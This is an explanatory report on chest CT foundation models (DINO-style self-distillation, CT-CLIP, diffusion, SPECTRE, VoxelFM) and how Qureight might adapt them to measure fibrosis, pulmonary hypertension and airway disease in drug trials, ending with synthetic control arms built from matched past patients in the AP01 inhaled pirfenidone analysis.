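1. A program takes two large cubes and six small ones from the same region of a scan, then changes the contrast, blur or brightness window of each at random.
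2. The teacher processes the large cubes and the student processes all eight.
3. For each cube, the networks give a probability for each of a long list of categories. The categories have no names, and their meaning develops during training.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's for a different cube.
5. It then moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

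The loss in step 4 is the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ qₖ log pₖ

where qₖ is the teacher's probability for category k and pₖ is the student's. If there were two categories and the teacher gave them 0.9 and 0.1, a student that gave 0.5 to each would have a loss of 0.69. A perfect match would lower it to 0.33.

The two networks could also match perfectly by producing the same output for every scan, but they would then learn nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Updating the teacher slowly and adjusting its output help to prevent it.

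Self-distillation teaches a network to ignore whatever the program changes at random. This could be very useful for trials, because scanner settings alone can more than double a fibrosis reading. But CoralBay's random changes include blurring, so the student learns to give similar answers whether or not fine lines are sharp, and early scarring consists largely of fine lines. The student must also match the teacher from small cubes with an eighth of the volume of the large ones, which rewards recognising the kind of tissue more than judging how much of it there is.

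Gatopoulos and colleagues try to preserve detail by combining features from several levels of the network, from fine to coarse. Another solution, iBOT, hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for each hidden patch. The student doesn't have to predict the exact brightness of the hidden voxels, so it avoids some of the smoothing that comes with squared error.

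### Pairing scans with reports

Hospitals already hold a written description of most scans, the radiologist's report. CT-CLIP, released in 2024, was one of the first models trained on whole 3D chest scans paired with these reports. It adapts CLIP, a method for matching photographs with captions.

One network turns each scan into an embedding and another does the same for each report. In a batch of N scans and their N reports, training makes the embeddings of true pairs more similar and those of false pairs less similar. The loss for scan i is

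L = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between scan i and report j, and τ controls how strongly the loss penalizes mismatched pairs with high similarity. Once the model is trained, a user can type "emphysema" and find matching scans without training a separate detector.

This method works best with large batches, which are hard to fit in memory when each item is a whole scan. The original CLIP compared 32,768 pictures and captions at a time, while CT-CLIP's batch was eight. A scan can also be treated as a mismatch for another patient's report that partly fits it. If 30% of patients have a finding, a scan that shows it will be compared, in a batch of eight, with about two other patients' reports that mention it, and training will push the scan away from those reports.

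The scans and reports came from CT-RATE, a public collection that many later projects have also used. It has 25,692 scans from 21,304 patients, with labels for 18 kinds of abnormality. *OrganLens* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as 50,188 volumes, because the scanner's computer often produced more than one version of the same scan. Developers can therefore report very different totals for the same data, so there is reason to be careful with phrases like "millions of scans".

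The main weakness of reports for Qureight's purpose is that radiologists describe disease in words and rarely measure its volume. In the PROFILE patients, a typical year of progression would increase scar volume from 0.63 to 0.71 litres, and a radiologist might well write "stable" or "slightly worse". Training on reports alone therefore gives a model little signal for telling these two scans apart. Damron and colleagues argue more broadly that training on text limits a model to what radiologists chose to write down. Reports also rarely mention healthy organs, so Yamamoto and Kikuchi had to add about 110,000 template sentences stating that an organ looked normal.

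### Removing added noise

LCTfound, which trained on 105,184 lung scans, uses diffusion, the method behind many AI image generators. Ge and colleagues note that it also uses clinical information about the patients. A program adds random noise to a scan, and the network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. In the standard form of the method, the noisy scan is

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

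where x is the original scan, ε is the noise and a is a number between 0 and 1 that the program picks at random. The loss is the mean squared difference between the real noise and the network's prediction.

When a is 0.01, the scan is almost entirely noise, so the network has to rely on what it has learned about the general shape of a chest. When a is 0.99, the anatomy is clear, and the network has to separate light grain from real fine structure. This is useful practice because scar lines can look a lot like grain. At this level, if a scan's brightness has a standard deviation of 361 Hounsfield units, the figure for CT-RATE, the added grain would have a standard deviation of about 36 units.

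For that reason, diffusion is probably the best of the four tasks at preserving fine texture. But real scans, especially low-dose ones, already contain noise, and the network learns that noise as if it were part of the patient. Using such a model to clean up scans before measuring them is also risky, because it could remove faint scarring or add a plausible but false line. A trial would need to rule this out first.

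### SPECTRE and DALE-CT

SPECTRE, described in *Scaling Self-Supervised and Cross-Modal Pretraining for Volumetric CT Transformers* (Claessens, Viviers and colleagues, 2025), combines several of these ideas. The network first trains with DINO and iBOT, weighted equally, and then learns to match scans with reports. The second stage uses SigLIP, which classifies each scan-report pair separately as a match or mismatch and so depends less on large batches. This order makes sense because the network learns to see detail before it learns from the reports which findings doctors care about.

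SPECTRE also uses two transformers to reduce the number of comparisons needed to process a whole scan. The first compares patches within each block of the scan, and the second compares summaries of the blocks. SPECTRE's patches are 16 × 16 × 8 points, so the example scan would have 38,400 of them. Blocks of 128 × 128 × 64 points would each contain 512 patches, and the scan would have 75 such blocks. The first transformer would make about 20 million comparisons per round instead of 1.5 billion, and the second would add fewer than 6,000.

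The saving comes with a loss of fine detail. Each block's summary consists of one learned embedding and the average of all its patch embeddings, so a change in one patch's embedding shifts the average by only 1/512 as much. A developer who wants to outline scar can use the individual patch embeddings, which are still available.

DALE-CT instead processes a scan one slice at a time. Damron and colleagues group the slices into slabs 12 mm thick. They take two large views from the middle slice of a slab and eight small ones from slices chosen at random, then train one network, without a teacher, to give all ten similar embeddings. To stop the network from giving every scan the same embedding, a second term in the loss pushes the embeddings of different scans to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud.

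Because the views come from different depths, the network learns how anatomy changes from slice to slice. Its embeddings can be used to sort shuffled slices from head to foot, even though the network was never given their positions. This was not possible with a version trained on single slices. The network can also use each scan at its original resolution.

Information about the order of the slices did not make DALE-CT better at recognising disease, though. It also made the model's representation of organ boundaries smoother but less sharp. For measuring scar, the loss of sharpness outweighs the gain in smoothness, because a small boundary error can be as large as a year of progression.

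Gatopoulos and colleagues have more direct evidence that 3D helps with outlining. On abdominal organs, a model with a 2D encoder and a 3D decoder reached a Dice score of 0.74, and a fully 3D model reached 0.80. The fully 3D model had also trained on abdominal scans, so its 3D encoder may not explain the whole difference. Still, a 3D model seems the right choice for Qureight, which sells volume measurements.

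### What the reported results measure

Most of these tests measure how well a model recognises a disease, and many use the AUROC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Training scans | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 25,692 chest scans with reports | Less accurate than TotalFM for five of six organs |
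| TANGERINE | Over 98,000 low-dose chest scans | AUROC of 0.894 for lung cancer within a year |
| CoralBay | About 11,000 scans, nearly half abdominal | AUROC of 0.74 for malignant lung nodules |
| SPECTRE | Public CT scans only | Best of 11 models in four of six tests |
| DALE-CT-2S | 25,692 chest scans, all with organ outlines and some with outlines of abnormalities | AUROC of 0.825 across CT-RATE's abnormalities |

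The table can't show which method is best, because the tests differ. For instance, TANGERINE's cancer score comes from patients in SUMMIT, the study that also supplied many of the model's training scans, though McConnell and colleagues excluded the test patients from training.

The version of DALE-CT that scored 0.825 also learned from outlines of organs and abnormalities. The version trained on 287,000 scans used no outlines, and on CT-RATE it only matched a smaller model trained with organ outlines. Using eleven times as many scans therefore helped about as much as adding organ outlines, which existing software can draw automatically. Qureight already has outlines of fibrosis and airways from its earlier work, and these may help it more than a large number of extra scans.

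Pretraining also added little when researchers had plenty of labelled scans. After fine-tuning, CoralBay's larger model had an AUROC of 0.82 for malignant nodules, compared with 0.81 for a similar network without pretraining. For pancreatic tumours, a carefully tuned U-Net without pretraining did slightly better than CoralBay, with a Dice score of 0.75 compared with 0.73. The case for a foundation model therefore depends mostly on diseases with few labelled scans.

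For drug trials, the bigger problem is that a model can recognise disease well without seeing fine detail. DALE-CT classified scans about as accurately when given only one slice in eight. A radiologist can often recognise emphysema from a few slices, but nobody could measure a 5% change in scar volume from so few.

A model could easily miss such a change. In the example scan, each patch covers about 2 mL, so the 0.08 litres of scar that an average PROFILE patient gained in a year would fill about 40 of the 19,200 patches, or 0.2% of the scan. If a model averages all its patches into one summary, that change almost disappears. Ge and colleagues built OrganLens to reduce this dilution by producing a separate summary for each of 11 organs. Its heart summary achieved an AUROC of 0.953 for an enlarged heart, compared with 0.917 for the best rival model.

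Ge and colleagues also tested OrganLens on repeat scans from an American lung screening trial. It ranked patients by risk better than the other models in 11 of 12 comparisons. This test is closer to what Qureight needs, but predicting who will become ill is different from measuring how much a lung has changed. A better test would be to scan patients twice within minutes, as Lee and colleagues did, and check that the model finds no change. The developer could then check whether the model finds more change between scans taken a year apart than between those taken minutes apart.

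### What the public collections lack

The most important gap in the data is the shortage of repeat scans. CT-RATE has only 4,388 more scans than patients, so at most about a fifth of its patients have a second scan. The scans used to pretrain TotalFM were all taken between 1 January and 15 May 2024, too short a period to show much progression in most lung diseases. Screening studies follow people from year to year, but mostly smokers and former smokers without a diagnosed lung disease.

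Scans of rare diseases are also hard to find. CoralBay's chest scans come from two COVID-19 collections and two lung nodule collections. One of the nodule collections, LUNA16, is a subset of the other, so the model trained on 888 scans twice, and on about 10,450 different scans in total rather than 11,300. About three-quarters of the different scans come from the COVID-19 collections. None of the collections focuses on lung fibrosis, asthma or pulmonary hypertension.

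McConnell and colleagues' tests include the finding "pulmonary fibrotic sequela", which means scarring left by earlier damage. A patient with scarring from an old infection could have that label, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well the model performs on IPF.

All of CT-RATE's scans were taken without contrast dye. Vessels inside the lung show up well against air, but without dye it is difficult to tell the blood from the walls of the heart and large arteries. Doctors investigating pulmonary hypertension often want to see that boundary, so Qureight would probably need other scans for this disease.

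Qureight may have an advantage over most academic groups here, because trials produce repeat scans of patients with a confirmed diagnosis, using the same settings each time. Even a few thousand of these could be more useful for measuring change than another 100,000 single scans from routine care. Repeat scans could also improve training. Two scans of the same patient on the same day differ in breathing and noise but not in disease, so they would make better pairs for self-distillation than pairs made by artificially blurring one scan.

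### Privacy and consent

Qureight needs permission to train on trial scans. Patients who join a trial agree to certain uses of their data, which may not include training a commercial model for other drug companies. The company running the trial may also object to helping its competitors. Qureight hasn't disclosed how many of its trial scans it is allowed to train on.

Asking every patient for permission to use their hospital scans is rarely practical. TotalFM's pretraining used 286,667 sets of images from 119,275 patients at eight Japanese institutions, with approval from a hospital ethics board. In England, patients can opt out of having confidential information used for research, but the opt-out generally does not cover anonymous data, so whether it applies to a scan depends largely on whether the scan is really anonymous.

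Even with the patient's name removed, a scan file still records details such as the date, the hospital and the scanner, and a few of these could identify someone with a rare disease. Removing them all protects the patient but makes the scan less useful, because researchers need the dates to measure change and the scanner settings to correct for differences between machines. A common compromise is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals between scans.

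The finished model can also create privacy problems. McConnell and colleagues criticise a Google model for chest CT because users must send their scans to Google's cloud, which some hospitals can't do with sensitive data. They released TANGERINE so that hospitals can run it on their own computers. Qureight already receives scans from trial sites, so this should matter less for its customers. Patients who withdraw are a harder problem, because deleting a scan from storage is easy but removing its influence from a trained model may require training the model again.

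### Commercial chest models

Qureight won't be the first company with a foundation model of the chest. In August 2025, Optellum (2025), based in Oxford and Houston, announced what it called the world's first foundation model "built for precision lung care in real-world settings", with an initial focus on lung cancer. CT-CLIP was already public, so Optellum's claim to be first depends on those qualifications.

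Optellum's advantage is its data. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported that the training scans include some from DART, a research programme led by the University of Oxford that links lung screening scans with clinical and molecular information. Optellum says the model's uses also include following patients over time and speeding up clinical trials. It could therefore compete with Qureight, particularly if Qureight returns to its earlier plan to work on lung cancer.

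HOPPR introduced its chest model on 23 July 2026, six days before Qureight announced its funding. The model takes a 3D scan and writes a description of the lungs, heart, bones and other parts of the chest, according to Imaging Technology News' *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR* (2026). HOPPR offers it to other developers, and its staff help them evaluate it and build it into their products. The training data are proprietary and come from several facilities, according to Hall's *HOPPR Unveils New AI Foundation Model for Chest CT* (2026).

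A written description is useful to a company building software for radiologists, but a drug trial needs numbers, so HOPPR is a less direct competitor than Optellum. But if imaging companies can license a chest model like HOPPR's, or download an open one such as TANGERINE or SPECTRE, having a foundation model will not set Qureight apart for long. Qureight's repeat scans, radiologists' outlines and experience of running trials would be harder to copy.

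## Adapting the model to a new disease

Before a drug company can use a chest model, Qureight has to turn it into a measurement of a particular disease. The Next Web reports that this step takes one or two months with the foundation model and about a year without it. Qureight hasn't published a breakdown of either figure or said whether a model counts as finished when it first draws sensible outlines or when it is ready for a trial. Those two points could be many months apart.

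### The steps that pretraining shortens

| Step | Likely effect of a pretrained base model |
|---|---|
| Collecting scans of the disease | Small, since patients and permissions are just as hard to find |
| Expert labelling | Large, if the model needs fewer labelled scans |
| Training | Large |
| Testing at outside hospitals | Better results, perhaps, but little time saved |
| Checking repeatability | Small |
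| Documents for regulators and clients | Small |

Pretraining doesn't shorten scan collection, outside testing or repeatability checks. If these steps take four months of the year, the whole job takes at least four months, even if labelling and training become instant. The one-to-two-month figure therefore most likely describes a first working version, built from scans Qureight already holds.

On that reading, the claim is believable. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported that the imaging software company DeepHealth adapted a model from HOPPR into a chest X-ray classifier and deployed it within weeks. But a classifier only has to recognise a disease, and an X-ray is a single 2D image, so this was easier than measuring disease in 3D.

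A base model could save the most time in labelling. Suppose one scan takes three hours to outline, and two radiologists can each spare ten hours a week. They would need 30 weeks to label 200 scans, and in one month they could label about 29. These numbers are illustrative, and correcting draft outlines would be faster. But if the numbers are roughly right, the claim probably depends largely on whether a pretrained model works well with about 30 labelled scans.

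Outside testing is important because accuracy often falls at a new hospital. *JECT* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 173,185 chest scans. Small classifiers built on it had an AUROC of 0.875 on CT-RATE, the collection that supplied their labels, and 0.798 on a different collection. Some of the drop may be because the two collections label disease differently.

Pretraining seems to reduce such losses. In *nnFoundation* (2026), networks trained from scratch had a Dice score of 0.704 on data unlike their training data, and pretrained networks scored 0.045 higher. But Damron and colleagues found that adding outlines of abnormalities as training labels improved DALE-CT's results on CT-RATE but not on outside data.

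### Probes, decoders and fine-tuning

The cheapest way to adapt a model is to train a probe on its embeddings while its own weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows bronchiectasis, the simplest probe is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

Here z is the scan's embedding, w is a list of weights, one for each number in z, b is a constant and p is the predicted probability. If the embedding has 864 numbers, the probe has only 865 values to fit, so a few hundred scans may be enough. Each scan needs one label, "yes" or "no". The developer runs every scan through the base model once, saves the embeddings, and can then train the probe on an ordinary computer.

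A single embedding for the whole scan doesn't show which voxels are scar. To outline the scar, the developer adds a segmentation decoder, which enlarges the embeddings of individual patches into an outline. Gatopoulos and colleagues kept the 847 million weights of their larger CoralBay model fixed and trained a decoder with 22.8 million. Training only the decoder takes far less computing than training the whole network, but it requires voxel-by-voxel outlines, the most expensive kind of label. Qureight sells volume measurements, so it will probably need decoders for most of its products.

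Full fine-tuning changes the base model's weights as well. The most common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model the size of CoralBay takes about 14 gigabytes, not counting the memory used for the scan. Full fine-tuning also produces a separate copy of the whole model for each disease. When there are few labels, a model with so many adjustable weights can learn quirks of the training scans instead of signs of the disease.

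The extra work of fine-tuning can improve results when there are enough labels. On one test of predicting whether lung nodules are malignant, CoralBay's AUROC rose from 0.80 with fixed weights to 0.91 after fine-tuning. A similar network without pretraining scored 0.83, slightly better than the fixed version. For pancreatic tumours, fine-tuning raised the Dice score from 0.67 to 0.73.

### VoxelFM

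In *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can handle new tasks while its weights stay fixed. Their model, VoxelFM, is a 12-layer transformer with patches of 14 × 14 × 14 points. It learned by self-distillation, including the version with hidden patches, without radiologists' reports.

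The team reports a training set of 137,107 CT studies from 34 public collections. The individual collections add up to only about 98,000, so the total may count several versions of some scans. Nearly two-thirds of those 98,000 are chest scans. None of the collections focuses on lung fibrosis, asthma, bronchiectasis or pulmonary hypertension.

The team then froze VoxelFM's weights and trained probes and decoders on its embeddings. They did the same for four other models: Merlin, RadFM, M3D and CT-CLIP.

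| Task | VoxelFM | Best of the other four | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising 18 chest abnormalities (AUROC) | 0.870 | 0.798 | Yes |
| Detecting blood clots in the lungs (AUROC) | 0.760 | 0.597 | Yes |
| Locating lung nodules (average error) | 8.4 mm | 19.7 mm | Yes |
| Estimating FVC (error in standard deviations) | 0.591 | 0.693 | No |
| Ranking lung cancer patients by survival (C-index) | 0.602 | 0.533 | No |
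| Outlining airways and vessels (Dice) | 0.579 | 0.601 | No |

VoxelFM is clearly good at recognising and locating disease. The other models might have done better with full fine-tuning, which Moreno-Aguado and colleagues did not test.

The survival result is weaker than the researchers' description suggests. They call VoxelFM the only model to predict survival above chance, but the test used 356 scans, and the confidence interval for VoxelFM's C-index runs from 0.502, barely above chance, to 0.702. The difference between VoxelFM and Merlin could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

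The FVC result matters more for Qureight, because the scans come from people with pulmonary fibrosis. If FVC follows a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone gives an error of about 0.80 standard deviations, so VoxelFM removed about a quarter of the error. Simply measuring the lungs would probably work better. The correlation of 0.82 between lung volume and FVC in the PROFILE patients implies an error of about

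0.80 × √(1 − 0.82²) ≈ 0.46

The two groups of patients differ, so this comparison is rough. One possible explanation is that VoxelFM's training randomly varied the size and proportions of the scans so the model would work on scans of any size. A network that learns to ignore size may lose some information about lung volume.

### How many labels pretraining saves

Foundation models can greatly reduce the number of labelled scans needed to recognise disease. With 184 labelled scans, VoxelFM detected COVID-19 almost as well as Merlin did with about 920. McConnell and colleagues found something similar for interstitial lung abnormalities, which can be an early sign of scarring. With 10% of the labels, their model TANGERINE outperformed every rival model trained on all of them. TANGERINE had an advantage, though, because many of its pretraining scans came from the same screening study.

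Outlining is a better test for Qureight. *VoxForge* (2026) describes a base model for CT, MRI and PET scans, and some of its tests use training sets of about 30 scans. VoxForge with 29 labelled scans matched SPECTRE with all 293 at outlining 20 structures in the body, but it reached a Dice score of only 0.17 at outlining strokes on brain CT with 27 scans.

| Task | Model | Fewer labelled scans | More labelled scans |
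|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting COVID-19 (AUROC) | VoxelFM | 0.74 with 184 | 0.81 with about 920 |
| Detecting COVID-19 (AUROC) | Merlin | 0.54 with 184 | 0.76 with about 920 |
| Detecting blood clots in the lungs (AUROC) | VoxelFM | 0.63 with 1,019 | 0.76 with about 5,100 |
| Outlining strokes (Dice) | VoxForge | 0.17 with 27 | 0.43 with 272 |

An early stroke often appears on a scan as a faint change in brightness with no sharp edge. Haze in the lung is similar, while airways and large vessels are more like organs, with clearer edges. Thirty scans might therefore be enough for Qureight to build a good model of some structures but far too few for others.

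A developer can sometimes predict how many labels a task will need. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, fitted curves to the results of chest X-ray classifiers and found that 50 labelled cases were enough to forecast where accuracy would level off. A developer could start this way on each new disease with little labelling, but the forecast may not work for difficult outlines. VoxForge's stroke score rose by about 0.11 per doubling of the labels between 27 and 68 scans. At that rate it would have reached about 0.53 with 272 scans, but the actual score was 0.43.

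All of these results compare pretrained models with each other or with themselves. The commercial claim compares adapting a pretrained model with building one from scratch, and the savings look smaller on that comparison. *nnFoundation* reports an average gain of 0.03 in Dice score over training from scratch with ten labelled scans across six collections, with the largest gains on very small training sets. For outlining organs, CoralBay had no clear advantage over nnU-Net, a tool that automatically sets up a U-Net for each task, even with few labels. It did better than nnU-Net on liver and pancreatic tumours when labels were scarce.

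With all the labels, even that advantage mostly disappeared. The fine-tuned CoralBay and nnU-Net both scored 0.84 on the liver collection, and on the kidney collection CoralBay scored 0.82 and nnU-Net 0.81. Once Qureight has a few hundred labelled scans of a disease, a well-tuned U-Net may be just as good as its foundation model.

Qureight could also pretrain on the outlines it already has. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) reports that a model pretrained on 21 scans with 672 outlines transferred about as well as one pretrained on 5,050 scans without labels, and took 40 hours of computing instead of 1,152. A larger version, adapted with 512 labelled scans, matched self-supervised models adapted with 1,024. The task was outlining organs and similar structures, which resembles what the model had already learned. Pretraining on outlines of scar may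 therefore help less with mucus or heart chambers.

### Pulmonary hypertension

Qureight has already tried its software on one form of pulmonary hypertension. In chronic thromboembolic pulmonary hypertension (CTEPH), old blood clots block arteries in the lungs. Surgeons can remove the clots, but the pressure stays high in some patients, so doctors usually measure it afterward by passing a catheter through the right side of the heart.

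In *Pulmonary Blood Volumes on CT Predict Residual Pulmonary Hypertension Post-Pulmonary Endarterectomy*, Ghani and colleagues (2025) used Vascul8 to measure blood vessels on CT scans of patients who had pulmonary endarterectomy. According to Qureight (2025), the software measured arteries and veins separately and identified patients at high risk of residual pulmonary hypertension. The company argues that doctors could then reserve the catheter for those patients.

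Qureight's announcement omits the number of patients and the accuracy of the predictions, both of which matter for deciding who can safely skip the catheter. Qureight's Simon Walsh is one of the paper's authors. Still, the study suggests that Qureight can apply an existing measurement to a new disease without a foundation model, at least when the structure being measured stays the same.

Research on other tests suggests roughly how accurate Vascul8 would have to be. *The value of vector ECG in predicting residual pulmonary hypertension* followed 66 patients after surgery, 28 of whom (42%) had residual disease. Skipping the catheter for patients with a normal vector ECG, an electrical test of the heart, would have avoided 15% to 48% of the procedures, depending on the cut-off, but could have missed up to 36% of the patients with residual disease.

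Comparing the sizes of the heart's two main chambers on CT may work better. When pressure in the lung arteries is high, the right side of the heart pumps harder and tends to enlarge. *Computed Tomography Pulmonary Angiography Prediction of Adverse Long-Term Outcomes* studied 33 patients before and after surgery. The ratio of the left chamber's size to the right's identified 91% of cases with clearly raised pressure and was normal in 88% of the others. If 42 of 100 patients had residual disease, a test this accurate would let about 55 people avoid the catheter, including about four who needed it.

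That study was small, and a cut-off usually does worse in new patients. Even so, a measurement based on vessels alone would have to perform fairly well to match its result. None of Qureight's five current measurements covers the heart, so a good model for this disease would probably need to outline the heart chambers as well.

#### Why a scan doesn't show pressure

Doctors diagnose pulmonary hypertension when the average pressure in the lung arteries reaches about 20 mmHg at rest. That pressure depends on three things:

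P = Q × R + W

Here Q is the blood flow through the lungs, R is the resistance of the vessels and W is the pressure where blood leaves the lungs and enters the left heart. Radiology Assistant's *Pulmonary Hypertension and Thromboembolic disease* explains that pressure in the pulmonary artery can rise because vessels are blocked or because the left heart is diseased. For example, one patient might have a flow of 5 litres a minute, a resistance of 5 units and a left-heart pressure of 10 mmHg, while another has the same flow, a resistance of 2 units and a left-heart pressure of 25 mmHg. Both have a pulmonary artery pressure of 35 mmHg, but they need different treatment.

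An ordinary CT scan shows anatomy but does not directly measure any of these quantities. Vessel volume is also a poor guide to resistance, because the resistance of a tube depends on the fourth power of its radius. If a vessel becomes 10% narrower, its volume falls by 19% but its resistance rises by 52%. Some of the disease is in vessels less than half a millimetre wide, too small for a normal scan to show clearly. UHN Research's *Predicting Disease Severity with AI* reports that even scoring the visible blockages on CT does not reliably predict how severe CTEPH is.

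This also affects the timetable. A radiologist can outline the vessels on a scan but can't label it with the pressure inside them, so Qureight would need patients who had a scan and a catheter test to measure that pressure close together. A pretrained model may need fewer of these patients, but it doesn't make them easier to find.

### Asthma and bronchiectasis

In asthma, the airways become inflamed and narrow. A drug company may want to know whether a treatment thins the airway walls, clears mucus or lets trapped air escape. Qureight's published fibrosis software measures scarring and total airway volume, so its training labels cover none of these three effects.

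Airway walls are hard to measure because they are so thin. A common measure is the wall's share of the airway's cross-section:

wall share = 1 − (inner diameter / outer diameter)²

In an airway 3 mm wide inside and 5 mm outside, the wall makes up 64% of the cross-sectional area. If blurring makes the wall look 0.1 mm thicker on both its inner and outer surfaces, the diameters become 2.8 and 5.2 mm and the share rises to 71%. That error could hide the effect of a drug. The wall in this example is 1 mm thick, and Thillai and colleagues converted scans to a resolution of 1.4 mm before measuring fibrosis, so Qureight would need finer scans and probably a different base resolution.

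Mucus creates a different problem because a plug fills the airway with material about as dense as soft tissue, so it can look like a blood vessel on a scan. Software that follows air-filled tubes may stop at the plug and miss the branches beyond it. If a drug clears the plug, the measured airway volume could jump even though the airway has not widened. Measuring mucus directly would require radiologists to label plugs, preferably on scans from before and after treatment.

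Trapped air stays in the lungs after the patient breathes out. It shows up best on a scan taken at the end of that breath, but routine chest scans are taken when the lungs are full. Healthy lung becomes denser as it empties, so a model trained mostly on full lungs could misclassify normal tissue as haze. Qureight would need breathing-out scans for both pretraining and testing, and it has not disclosed whether it has many.

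Bronchiectasis looks closer to Qureight's existing work because it widens the airways, which Air8 measures. But scarring also widens airways, so a larger airway volume isn't enough to identify the cause. Radiologists often compare an airway's width with that of the artery beside it. To do the same, software would have to match each airway to its artery. Clusters of widened airways can resemble honeycombing, so a model trained on scarring might label some of them as fibrosis. Because the widening is permanent, a drug trial is more likely to find a change in mucus or wall thickness than in airway volume.

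There is little public evidence on adapting base models to airways. VoxelFM scored 0.579 on a test that combines airway interiors, airway walls, arteries and veins. CT-CLIP, pretrained only on chest scans and with about a fifth as many studies, scored 0.601, though the difference in scores could be due to chance. Moreno-Aguado and colleagues say their segmentation results are not meant to compete with specialised software. Qureight's airway outlines from fibrosis patients should still help, because they could be used to produce first drafts for radiologists to extend and correct.

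### Errors in the base model

Disease models built on the same base model can all inherit its mistakes. For example, the base model might give two scans the same embedding even though one shows slightly more scar. Every probe would then give both scans the same result, however many labels it was trained on, because the embedding omits the difference. Fine-tuning can recover some of the lost detail, but it takes more labels, and Qureight would have to do it separately for each disease.

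Switching to another base model may not solve this. *Big, Bright, or Invisible* (2026) compared ten CT models with fixed weights, and all of them did worse on subtle findings than on conspicuous ones. Accuracy varied much more between findings than between models. Five of the ten had trained on CT-RATE, which could partly explain their shared weaknesses.

The base model can also store information that is unwanted in a trial. When Moreno-Aguado and colleagues used embeddings to search for scans with the same abnormality, VoxelFM and competing models did barely better than chance. The researchers suggest that the scanner's make, its settings and the part of the body in view may affect the embeddings more than the disease does.

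In a trial, a scanner upgrade could therefore shift the scar, airway and vessel measurements together. A drug company might take their agreement as confirmation of a real change in the lungs, when all three had the same fault. If the trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or placebo at each site, the upgrade should affect both groups about equally and mostly add noise. A comparison with past patients lacks this protection, because their scans may come from different machines.

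If its disease models share a base, Qureight could use one set of same-day repeat scans to check them all, and a correction to the base could improve every model. But changing the base changes its embeddings, so Qureight would have to retrain the probes and decoders, retest each disease model and maintain the old version for trials already under way.

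## Replacing placebo patients with matched past patients

Qureight builds synthetic control arms from the records of people who never joined the trial. The name is a little misleading because the patients are usually real. *Real‐world evidence to support regulatory decision‐making for medicines* explains that they are called synthetic because they were never part of the group that the trial would have randomised. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development* describes some "virtual" control arms that contain outcomes generated by a model. The past patients Qureight calls "digitally-twinned" are real people, and their breathing test results are real too.

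The records can come from the placebo groups of earlier trials or from routine care. Trials measure patients more consistently, and people who join one trial probably resemble those who join another, but routine care has many more patients. Qureight describes its patients as "real-world", which normally means routine care.

### What random assignment provides

Random assignment makes the drug and placebo groups alike on average in everything, including things nobody has measured, such as an inherited tendency to scar quickly. Chance can still make two small groups differ. The usual confidence intervals and p-values account for chance differences, but not for a systematic difference between people who joined a trial and people who didn't.

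A randomised trial also follows both groups over the same months, with the same equipment and schedule of visits. If it is blinded, patients and staff don't know who is taking the drug. That matters for FVC, because a hopeful patient may blow harder and a hopeful nurse may coach better. A company that uses past patients loses these protections and still has to argue that the two groups are comparable.

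### A trial with no placebo group

Avalyn Pharma, an American company, developed AP01, an inhaled form of pirfenidone. At the higher dose tested, AP01 exposes the rest of the body to about a fifteenth as much of the drug as the pills do, which should reduce side effects. *Inhaled pirfenidone solution (AP01) for IPF* (West, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2023) reports the first trial of repeated doses in patients, called ATLAS. The researchers randomly assigned 91 people with IPF to 50 mg once a day or 100 mg twice a day, and everyone knew which dose they were getting. There was no placebo group because approved drugs already existed and patients could not take them during the trial.

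Over 48 weeks, FVC fell by 34 mL on the higher dose and 188 mL on the lower one. This is promising, but it rests on few patients. Three people on the higher dose gained 450, 600 and 830 mL. The 28 patients on that dose who had a breathing test at week 48 lost 40 mL on average, so the other 25 must have lost

(28 × 40 + 450 + 600 + 830) / 25 = 120 mL

Leaving out only the best results is unfair to the drug, but it shows how much the average depends on three people.

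The result also depends on the choice of analysis. West and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the doses of 4.5 points of predicted FVC when they estimated each group's rate of decline, but a difference of 0.7 points when they compared the averages at week 48. They describe the two analyses as consistent, but the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

Avalyn still needed to know how patients would have done without the drug. A 2023 analysis, *Inhaled pirfenidone (AP01) forced vital capacity (FVC) data from the ATLAS study*, compared the higher dose with the placebo groups of three earlier IPF trials. The researchers gave some ATLAS patients more weight than others so that the group's averages matched those of each earlier trial. AP01 did significantly better than placebo in all three comparisons.

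### Qureight's analysis of AP01

Qureight (2025) announced a further comparison in June 2025, this time with individual patients from its own database. The method had five steps:

1. Qureight took past IPF patients who had never had treatment and removed those who would not have met the trial's entry rules. ATLAS required an age of at least 40, a diagnosis within five years and an FVC between 40% and 90% of the predicted value.
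2. It used AI measurements of the scans, along with clinical data, to narrow these patients to a closely matched pool.
3. A program drew over 10,000 control groups at random from the pool.
4. Qureight kept the 1,000 groups that best matched the treated patients at the start.
5. It compared the change in FVC over 48 weeks in these groups with the change on the higher dose of AP01.

Qureight's announcement does not list the matching variables or define the best match. A common measure is the standardised difference:

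d = |x̄₁ − x̄₂| / s

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the two groups' averages for a variable such as age, and s is its standard deviation. Researchers often aim for a value below 0.1. The average age of the ATLAS patients on the higher dose was 71.3, with a standard deviation of 8.1 years, so a control group with an average age of 72 would meet that target.

Two groups can have the same average and still contain different people. If every treated patient had 0.5 L of scar, a control group in which half had 0.2 L and half had 0.8 L would have the same average scar volume. A good method would therefore also compare the spread of each variable.

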